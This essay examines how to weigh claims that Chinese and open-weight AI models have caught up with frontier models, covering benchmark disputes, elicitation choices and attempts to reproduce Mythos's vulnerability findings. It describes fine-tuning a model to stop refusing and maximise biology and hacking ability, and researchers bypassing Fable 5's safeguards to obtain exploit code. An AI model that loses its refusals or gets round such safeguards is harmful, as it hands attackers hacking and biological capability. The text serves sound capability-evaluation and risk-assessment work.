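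CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score for V4 Pro, which makes it less likely that CAISI ran the model incorrectly. The SWE-Bench Verified results are less clear. V4 Pro's score fell from 80.6% in DeepSeek's table to 74% in CAISI's, while Opus 4.6's fell only from 80.8% to 79%. DeepSeek used its own scaffold, so it might have tested its model under favourable conditions. But CAISI used a standard scaffold with a limited budget, which might have suited Opus 4.6 better. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

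### Objections to CAISI's result

Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of it. Ollin, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, thought the most likely explanation was that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks. But ollin also gave a less charitable reading, in which the US government had found that US models do best on tests that only the US government can run. Ollin would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluator had reached the opposite conclusion.

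That complaint is fair for PortBench, but it doesn't apply to ARC-AGI-2, because the ARC Prize Foundation built that test and keeps its questions. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by even more on ARC-AGI-2. Committing to a list of tests in advance stops an evaluator from choosing them by their results, but the evaluator can still choose tests on which it expects a particular country's models to do well.

CAISI's choice of reference models raises a separate difficulty. Its headline compares V4 Pro with GPT-5, but GPT-5 is missing from its table of results. The comparison comes from a statistical model fitted to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks, so readers can't check it test by test. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. It chose GPT-5.4 mini because that was the only US model left after it excluded those that cost much more per token or did much worse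 on public benchmarks. A reader who accepted DeepSeek's figures would have wanted a price comparison with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The choice of model for the price comparison affects the verdict on cost, but not the eight-month estimate.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda, but gives no evidence that its tests were biased. The article also points out that Artificial Analysis's index shows a roughly constant gap between US and Chinese models, whereas CAISI shows a widening one. That disagreement is about the trend over several years, and V4 Pro could be eight months behind whether or not the gap was widening.

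The index did make V4 Pro look closer to the leaders. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), it scored 52, against 60 for GPT-5.5, the leading closed model. The firm noted that the gap remained wide on the hardest tests, such as research-level physics, where the three best open-weight models scored 4–12% and GPT-5.5 scored 27%. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests with harder ones, removed a saturated one and gave more weight to tasks that require tools. V4 Pro then scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 55, so the gap grew from 8 points to 11. The two versions use different scales, and some of the change may come from the new mix of subjects, but a wider gap is what one would expect if easy tests had understated it.

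Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to that average, though an average over three years can't show how far behind a particular model is. DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months is closer to CAISI's than the headlines suggested, and neither estimate supports the claim that V4 Pro had matched the best models of the time.

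### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI wrote in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) largely agreed the next day, scoring K3 at 57, comparable with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind the two leaders. This check wasn't fully independent, because Moonshot had taken two of its own 35 results from Artificial Analysis.

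Kimi K3's results against rival models varied widely by subject. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 came first in a human-preference ranking of models' ability to build web pages, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. It also reported that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

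K3 did well on at least one test its developer couldn't prepare for. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came second only to Fable 5, by 1,543 points to 1,574, on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work with large collections of documents. K3 therefore seems to have been close to the leaders at some kinds of work and a long way behind at others, rather than simply good at public tests and bad at private ones.

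The overall lag depends on how an index combines these results. Scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate using Epoch AI's index, which accounts for each test's difficulty. New models can also quickly make a parity claim out of date. By November, *K2-Horizon* was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known errors in a set of mathematical papers, compared with 48.8% for K3.

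Moonshot's table needed at least one correction in a rival's favour. At launch, it listed K3 at 88.3 and Fable 5 at 84.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The later model card listed Fable 5 at 88.0, which cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3.

News reports also overstated Moonshot's claim. Moonshot had written that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a four-task test of optimising the small programs that run on AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported the same words as a claim about the model in general, which contradicted Moonshot's own statement that K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went further, based mostly on early rankings. A developer could have cited either article for a claim that Moonshot never made.

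### Who gains from an inflated claim

Moonshot and DeepSeek sell access to their models, so they gain if customers believe their models are nearly as good as the best ones. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output for K3, up from $4 for its previous model. The higher price is easier to justify for a model that seems to compete with Opus 4.8 than for one that is half a year behind.

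A developer that wants lighter duties also gains when people believe a rival has caught up, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies can both require less of them in that case. Neither company has to exaggerate, because it can quote the rival's launch post. The rival wants people to believe the claim too and has little reason to object, so agreement between the two should not count as independent confirmation.

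Axios pointed out that tougher safety rules could slow American companies just as China speeds up, and that restrictions on Chinese models could protect American companies at home. An American developer could therefore use a claim that K3 had caught up to argue for weaker rules on itself, a ban on its competitor, or both.

Some parties also have reasons to understate a rival's abilities. Axios noted that K3 threatened American companies' high prices and the enormous valuations that rest on their technological lead. Those companies would like customers and investors to think that cheap alternatives are far behind. A government that restricts chip exports may welcome evidence that its policy is working. The rival itself might not want to advertise that its model can help with hacking or biological weapons, since other countries might then restrict it.

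A developer can have reasons to tell investors that it is well ahead and to tell its safety reviewers that its rivals are equally capable. Statements that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight. DeepSeek's estimate that it was three to six months behind could have driven customers away, so it is better evidence than the near-ties in its table. Similarly, a developer's statement that a rival has caught up would be more convincing in a warning to its own shareholders than in an argument for relaxing its own safeguards.

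## How much does the result depend on how hard the tester tries?

Anyone who distrusts a rival's launch post can test the model themselves, at least if its weights are public. Their score will depend partly on how well they elicit the model's abilities. Some elicitation choices hardly matter, but others move a score by 10 or 20 points, which is as large as many of the gaps people argue about.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) documents most of these choices. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release, but judged its overall ability to be on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability on par with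 Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On PortBench, CAISI's held-out programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named.

These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, with standard errors:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
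| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |

Z.ai could reply that CAISI's tests didn't show the full capability of Z.ai's model. The strength of that objection depends on how much each testing choice affected the result and which model it favoured.

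### Prompts and scaffolds

The wording of the prompt usually matters least. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes an experiment that ran gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has 198 questions, so that range amounts to about 12 questions, and the differences were not statistically significant.

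CAISI saw a clearer effect from the prompt it used in its mathematics tests. The prompt, which came from Z.ai, tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. The prompt contains no mathematics, so the model was presumably losing marks for how it set out its answers. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three tests, about level with Opus 4.8, which scored between 95.7% and 97.3%. A tester who left out the prompt would have found GLM-5.2 behind.

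The prompt may have favoured GLM-5.2 slightly, if other models would also have gained from prompts written for them. CAISI probably didn't rerun every model with the prompt, since DeepSeek V4 Pro's three mathematics scores match those in CAISI's earlier assessment. Any such advantage makes little difference to the verdict, because nearly every strong model gets almost full marks on these tests.

Scaffolds have larger effects. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone shifted scores on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Even the programming interface used to reach the model can affect the result. On tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user, the AI developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the generic one that most services offer.

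CAISI ran its agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a task, with the same simple, general-purpose scaffold for every model. A shared scaffold stops the tester from favouring one model on purpose, but it may still suit one better than another. Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, so a plain one may have lowered GLM-5.2's scores more than Opus 4.8's. However, Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.2 isn't very sensitive to the choice of scaffold, at least on command-line work. Z.ai reported a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with one scaffold and 82.7 with the best one.

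### Token budgets

Testers normally cap the number of tokens a model can use on a task. A model that fails under a cap may be unable to do the task, or it may just have run out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raised the caps far above the usual levels and let models submit answers repeatedly.

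The effect of a larger token budget depended heavily on the test. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9. Gains on both tests varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, a much bigger budget added only 0.3 points. Scores on two software tests also rose very little, but only because testers already run them with generous budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a tenfold increase from 1 million tokens raised performance on these two tests by about 25%.

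Hacking tests are among the most sensitive to the token budget. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues looked at were still improving on a set of 71 hacking challenges when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI also reports that the leading models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled human roughly 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and on 14-hour tasks when given 50 million.

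The token budget also affects how far apart two models seem to be. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a small budget hides more of a strong model's ability than of a weak one's. A developer that wanted to find that a rival had caught up could therefore test both models on the same small budget, and the test would look fair.

On roughly 10–30% of tasks, however, depending on the test suite, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors. Some models also gain little from extra tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a testing exercise, describes a model that typically used up its whole token budget when it failed a task. Much larger budgets hardly raised its success rate on the Cybench hacking challenges, even though running out of tokens suggested that it needed more.

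CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens at 23%, and total input tokens, including everything the model rereads, at 2%. For example, a model that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique tokens, with a total input of 30 million, uses 300,000 + 92,000 + 600,000 = 992,000 weighted tokens. CAISI's 1 million cap can therefore allow more than 30 million unweighted tokens, and it isn't directly comparable with AISI's caps, which count every token equally.

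If a higher token cap would have helped the closed models more than GLM-5.2, CAISI understated how far behind GLM-5.2 was. That is plausible, but McFadyen and colleagues tested only OpenAI and Anthropic models, and a Chinese open-weight model a few months behind the leaders may not respond to extra tokens in the same way as an older American one.

Reasoning effort also affects the result. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, tested GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, at three effort settings. When the model got feedback as it worked, it passed 25.0% of 60 trials at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, it passed 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. The dip at medium is a difference of two trials, so it may well be chance. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at maximum effort, so Z.ai can't object that the effort setting was too low.

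### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts can change a score as much as the budget does. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a benchmark of reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form), gave GPT-6 Astra four attempts at each of 262 tasks. Astra succeeded every time on 191 tasks, three times on 33, twice on 23, once on 13 and never on 2. A developer could therefore truthfully report a success rate of 88% (the average across all attempts), 99% (tasks solved at least once) or 73% (tasks solved every time).

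If a model has a chance p of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a developer's model solves each task 60% of the time and a rival's solves it 30% of the time. With four attempts each, they reach 97% and 76%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. If only the rival's model gets four attempts, it leads 76% to 60%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts usually help less than this, but a mismatch in the number of attempts can still reverse a ranking.

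The right number of attempts to give a model depends on what an attacker could do. Someone looking for flaws in software on their own computer can let a model try hundreds of times, because a working attack is easy to recognise. Against a live network, each failure risks detection. A novice with ten conflicting pieces of laboratory advice may have no way to tell which is right. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't.

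### Precision and faulty hosting

Companies often save memory and money by storing a model's parameters as less precise numbers, which is called quantization. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. If the lower precision had any effect, it probably made the model slightly less capable than it would be for someone running the original.

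CAISI also ran the weights on its own servers, which avoided the errors that hosting services often introduce. When *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered the same model, gpt-oss-120b, their scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics test differed by up to 9.5 points. Differences in numerical precision may explain some of that, but Epoch AI also found faults in the services. Some cut answers short or returned nothing. One didn't receive the instruction about how much to reason, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Services made more mistakes with newer models, which people most want to compare.

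In an extreme example of truncation from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same model scored 0.08% on a mathematics test when limited to 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% when limited to 1,024. A service that quietly enforces a lower limit than it advertises causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic also found that a strict memory limit on the computer where a model carries out its tasks could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

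Nearly all of these faults lower scores, so an unnoticed fault in a test of a rival's model tends to produce a false negative. A developer with a clause like OpenAI's would then keep its safeguards.

CAISI checked for faults by reproducing Z.ai's reported scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. That is good evidence that the lower precision did no serious damage and that the servers worked for ordinary questions, but it's weaker evidence about the agentic tests. The programmer Simon Willison points out that tool calling, in which a model issues commands to other software, is particularly vulnerable to differences in hosting. A server could pass CAISI's check and still garble some tool calls on PortBench. GLM-5.2's 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, which also requires tools, makes a severe fault unlikely. Reproducing one of Z.ai's agentic scores would have been a better check.

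### Refusals and further training

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off. Most outsiders can't get these versions. With the safeguards on, blocked tasks would have counted as failures and GLM-5.2 would have looked closer to the leaders, as Kimi K3 probably did in Moonshot's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

CAISI tested each model without removing its trained refusals. In a separate check on 10 ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused, so refusals probably didn't lower its score on that test. If the closed models refused some tasks, the true gap in hacking ability is wider than CAISI reported.

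In biology, the bias could go the other way for some comparisons. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Scoring refusals as wrong answers would therefore underrate GLM-5.2 relative to the other Chinese models. CAISI's biology test recorded only whether a model answered and in how much detail, so it can't show which model knew more.

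CAISI did no further training on any model, which may be the largest gap between its tests and what a capable attacker could do. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, built on the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company reported a 50% improvement on its in-house coding test and attributed all the gains to additional training. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computers, so this improvement is closer to an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve than to a typical case. But a competitor that tested GLM-5.2 in July would have learned little about what the same base model could do by the end of the summer.

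OpenAI had tried to measure this kind of headroom a year earlier, before it released gpt-oss. The models are now far out of date, but the design is still instructive. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

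The extra training helped a lot in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of written questions, the released version scored zero because it wouldn't answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The training helped very little with hacking. The original model hadn't refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. None of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

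The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, but about the same on average across four outside biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though often by a small margin.

Those other open-weight models didn't get the same further training or tools. The researchers did work around refusals on the test where refusals mattered most, and they included a commercial research product, apparently based on a DeepSeek model, to estimate how much web browsing would help. But they acknowledged that they were underestimating the rival models' worst-case capabilities.

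OpenAI wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what attackers already had. Comparing it with rivals that hadn't been given the same extra training was a cautious choice, because it made gpt-oss seem to add more than it did. If the rivals came close without that training, they might have matched or beaten gpt-oss with it. The study is much less useful for deciding whether a rival has crossed a threshold, because nobody had measured how dangerous the three rival models could become with the same training.

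### Equal effort and best effort

Tuning only one of two models biases a comparison in that model's favour. Suppose a developer's own model scores 50 on a test with default settings and 65 after careful tuning, while a rival's scores 40 and 52. The developer's model leads by 10 points if neither is tuned and by 13 if both are. If the developer tunes only the rival's model, the rival leads 52 to 50, and the developer can announce that the rival has caught up. If it tunes only its own, its lead appears to be 25 points.

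The second mistake is likely to happen by default. A developer has months of experience with its own model and may have had the rival's for only a week. OpenAI's framework also requires it to test its own models thoroughly, but nothing requires it to test a competitor's as thoroughly. The first mistake takes deliberate effort, but a developer hoping for lighter duties has a reason to make that effort. Readers can only catch it if the developer publishes what it did to each model.

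Testers comparing two models can treat them equally or try to get the best out of each. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science represents nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises that marking should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to find out what each model can do. A prompt that works badly with a particular model reveals little about its ability.

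Capability thresholds concern what people could do with a model, so a claim that a rival has crossed one requires best effort on the rival's model, which shows what a determined person could get out of it. Equal effort shows which model does better under stated conditions. The effort spent on the developer's own model matters only for a parity claim, which requires comparable effort on both models.

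Testers can also define equal effort in several ways. They could equalise the settings, the tokens, the money or the hours of expert work, and get different results. On the reverse-engineering benchmark, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort solved 72.2% of tasks per attempt, using 34,200 output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort solved 55.8%, using 241,500 tokens, about seven times as many. The gap would have been different if both models had run at the same setting, and different again if both had used the same number of tokens.

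CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 mostly put equal effort into each model, though it used Z.ai's recommended settings for GLM-5.2 and tested the closed models without filters. Equal effort is a suitable test of Z.ai's claim, which was about performance at similar token use. The 19-point gap to Opus 4.8 on PortBench is about three times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it. A better scaffold might have closed much of the gap, judging by the 15% swing for Kimi K2 Thinking on a different test, but it might have helped Opus 4.8 too. The evidence therefore counts against Z.ai's claim, at least outside the public benchmarks Z.ai had in mind. CAISI's scores are only a lower bound on the most an attacker could do with GLM-5.2.

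A tester who makes a best effort by adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up fitting them to the test's particular questions. The International Network recommends tuning on one part of a test, reporting results from another, and recording every change. Testers also have no obvious point at which to stop, so one who finds nothing can always wonder whether more work would have found something.

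A tester can judge a negative result by running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this a positive control. Suppose a developer thinks a rival's model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or lack it, and the developer's procedure never finds an ability that isn't there. If the procedure brings out the ability in 90% of models that have it, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. If it works on only 30% of them, the probability falls only to about 41%. The developer's own model is the obvious control, but the developer knows how to get the best out of it, so the procedure may work less well on a rival's model. A negative result would then be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

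## Does reproducing a rival's showcased result prove equal capability?

Comparing two models properly takes a lot of work. A quicker way to argue that a capability is already widespread is to get a cheaper model to repeat something impressive that a leading model did. Success shows that the cheaper model can do that task under those conditions. But by then the answer is already known, and the conditions are often much easier than those the leading model faced.

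### AISLE's challenge to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic showcased several flaws that Mythos had found. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let a remote attacker take complete control of machines running its file-sharing service. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found this flaw and built a working attack without human help. Another, subtler flaw was in a related system, OpenBSD, and was 27 years old.

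AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, soon argued that cheaper models could do much of this. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, founder Stanislav Fort described cutting the flawed function out of FreeBSD's code, adding some context about where its input came from, and asking eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, to assess it. All eight spotted the flaw in a single attempt without tools. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

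The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B labeled the OpenBSD code robust, even though it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly.

Fort acknowledged that the models received the flawed function directly, often with hints. One hint was to consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps around, which is central to the OpenBSD flaw. Fort therefore called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they had to scan a whole program on their own. AISLE also didn't give Mythos the same extracts, so nobody knows how it would have done on this easier task.

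### Searching a whole file

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, tested how much the narrowed search had helped. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), its researchers gave five models either the whole file containing each flaw or just the flawed function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. They ran each test eight times. This table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was the right function with at least part of the right explanation:

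| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Gemini pointed to the right FreeBSD function in all eight of its function-only runs but didn't explain how the flaw worked. The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, was erratic. In one run it described the OpenBSD flaw completely, then concluded that the code was safe.

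Semgrep's headline was that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That seems too strong for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which always got part of the explanation once they had the function, but rarely all of it. The clearest result is that narrowing the search helped a lot. Opus 4.6 went from zero to eight on both flaws, so AISLE's first test had skipped a large part of the work.

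AISLE had already answered some of this objection three days before Semgrep published. Fort's *System Over Model* pointed out that Anthropic's own scaffold also narrows the search, by ranking files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. AISLE built a simple scaffold that summarises every file, asks a model to look for flaws in it, and then has the model review its findings several times. Given the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs. GPT-5.4 also found it in all three, compared with two out of eight with Semgrep's plain prompt. The two companies scored answers differently, but Semgrep's test probably understated what these models could do with better elicitation.

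AISLE's result is also narrower than it looks. Fort tuned the prompts for memory errors, which include the FreeBSD flaw, after Anthropic had announced that flaw. Fort reported no result for the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE also tried the scaffold on 15 flaws it had previously discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The models reliably found only a handful, and Fort presented the one they found most reliably.

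AISLE's best evidence comes from scanning code in which nobody knew where the bugs were. It ran the scaffold with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, on about 35,000 files from FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. The scan found real, unfixed bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another that seemed to be about 26 years old. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100. Cheap models can therefore find new flaws without being told where to look, though this doesn't show that they find as many as Mythos does, or equally serious ones.

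### Counting false alarms

A detector can find every flaw and still be useless. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, five of which contain flaws. Detector A flags all 1,000, finding all five flaws but raising 995 false alarms. Detector B flags six, finding four flaws and raising two false alarms. If an expert needs an hour to check each flagged function, A's list takes 1,000 hours and B's takes six. But a tester who showed both detectors only the five flawed functions would score A five out of five and B four, and would conclude that A was better.

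AISLE's first test had the same weakness. A reader, Chase Brower, gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the small models, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. A commenter in a forum discussion of AISLE's post, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw and judged that the models were bad even at that.

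On these figures, the models as a group were only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw in the vulnerable code as in FreeBSD's fixed version. The perfect detection score therefore means very little for most of them. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, which was right in all six runs.

AISLE's scaffold did much better. Across six models, it detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18. These counts exclude any other false alarms the models may have raised in the same file. In the scan of the whole kernel, hundreds of findings passed the model's own review, and AISLE examined only the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, so it might have missed the showcased flaw if that flaw had been in the code.

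An independent attempt to repeat AISLE's work gives a better idea of how many false positives to expect. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who sells a course on such methods ran AISLE's scaffold on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two open-weight models. Neither model's final list included the showcased flaw that Mythos had found. The researcher checked all 30 findings on the first model's list and found one real defect, which was unrelated to that flaw.

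That first failure was partly bad luck. When the researcher repeated the scan on the flawed file, the first model found the flaw in 17 of 17 runs, and the second model's review kept it in 11 of 14. An additional filter, which checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, cut the first list from 30 findings to five. It also kept the showcased flaw when the researcher submitted it separately. The models could evidently recognise the flaw, but without the filter a person would have had to pick it out of a long list of false positives.

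Mythos also raises false alarms, but Anthropic's showcase included only confirmed flaws, so it could not show how many. After someone ran Mythos on the data-transfer program curl, its creator, Daniel Stenberg, received reports of five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. His team judged that one was a real but minor vulnerability, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five reports on a heavily checked program are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but a fair comparison has to count Mythos's mistakes as well as its rivals'.

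### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker usually needs a working attack, which is much harder to produce than a description of a flaw. The full attack on FreeBSD was too big to fit in one message, so Mythos split it across 15. AISLE explained the size limit to its models and asked how they would get around it. None proposed Mythos's solution, but some suggested alternatives that Fort considered plausible. AISLE didn't try them. Fort accepted that inventing this kind of step might be what set Mythos apart, although giving the other models tools would probably narrow the gap.

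Anthropic's security team later tested every model on the same goal, taking full control of a program's execution, using 100 tasks chosen at random from an internal benchmark. In the results, published in September and quoted by Willison, the open-weight GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. If each model had only one trial per task, GLM-5.3 and Mythos differed by two tasks, which could easily be chance.

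If GLM-5.2 couldn't build these attacks, the older and weaker models that AISLE tested in April probably couldn't either. So a claim that open-weight models had matched Mythos at building attacks would probably have been false in April, but fairly close to the truth by September.

AISLE has avoided claiming equal capability. After the US government restricted Mythos in June, Fort argued in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company matched Mythos at finding flaws but not at writing attacks. He counted three FreeBSD flaws credited to AISLE and three to Anthropic in the same release cycle. In an April OpenSSL release, AISLE was credited with finding five flaws, and Anthropic with finding one of those five.

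These counts avoid some problems with the earlier tests, because the flaws were new and the software's maintainers had confirmed them. But they don't show how much time, computing power or expert labour each company used, and Anthropic may hardly have looked at OpenSSL. They also measure AISLE's whole operation, including its staff's expertise, which most users of an open-weight model don't have. Anyone can download AISLE's simpler scaffold, however, so an evaluator should include it when testing what an attacker could do with an open-weight model.

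### Conditions for a fair reproduction

Reproducing a result is good evidence of equal capability if:

- both models start with the same information, including any hints;
- they search the same code with comparable budgets;
- they have to deliver the same end product, such as a working attack;
- the tester counts false alarms, including any on repaired code;
- nobody chose the tasks after learning which model could do them.

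Choosing tasks after the results are known can favour either side. A showcase contains only the leading model's successes, so that model has a perfect record and a rival can at best match it. But a challenger can pick the easiest item in the showcase and ignore the rest. Anthropic avoided both problems in its September comparison by choosing tasks at random, though outsiders can't rerun it because the benchmark is internal.

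All three companies had commercial reasons to prefer their own conclusions. Anthropic could charge more for Mythos if nothing else matched it. AISLE sells a system built from widely available models, so it gains if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Semgrep found models did better when conventional software first picked out the interesting code, and admitted that this was "not unwelcome". AISLE published its models' full answers and Semgrep published its results for each run, which makes their findings easier to check.

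### The export-control directive of June 2026

The argument that other models could already do the same thing soon came up in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against hacking, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

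Anthropic responded the same day with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had reviewed the report that it believed had prompted the directive, and that the level of capability in the report was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5. It didn't publish any test results at that point. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Anthropic officials had also made the same argument about other models directly to the administration.

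In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, security experts then asked the government to lift the controls. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they argued that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could replicate the capability. Most of the experts had apparently not read Amazon's report.

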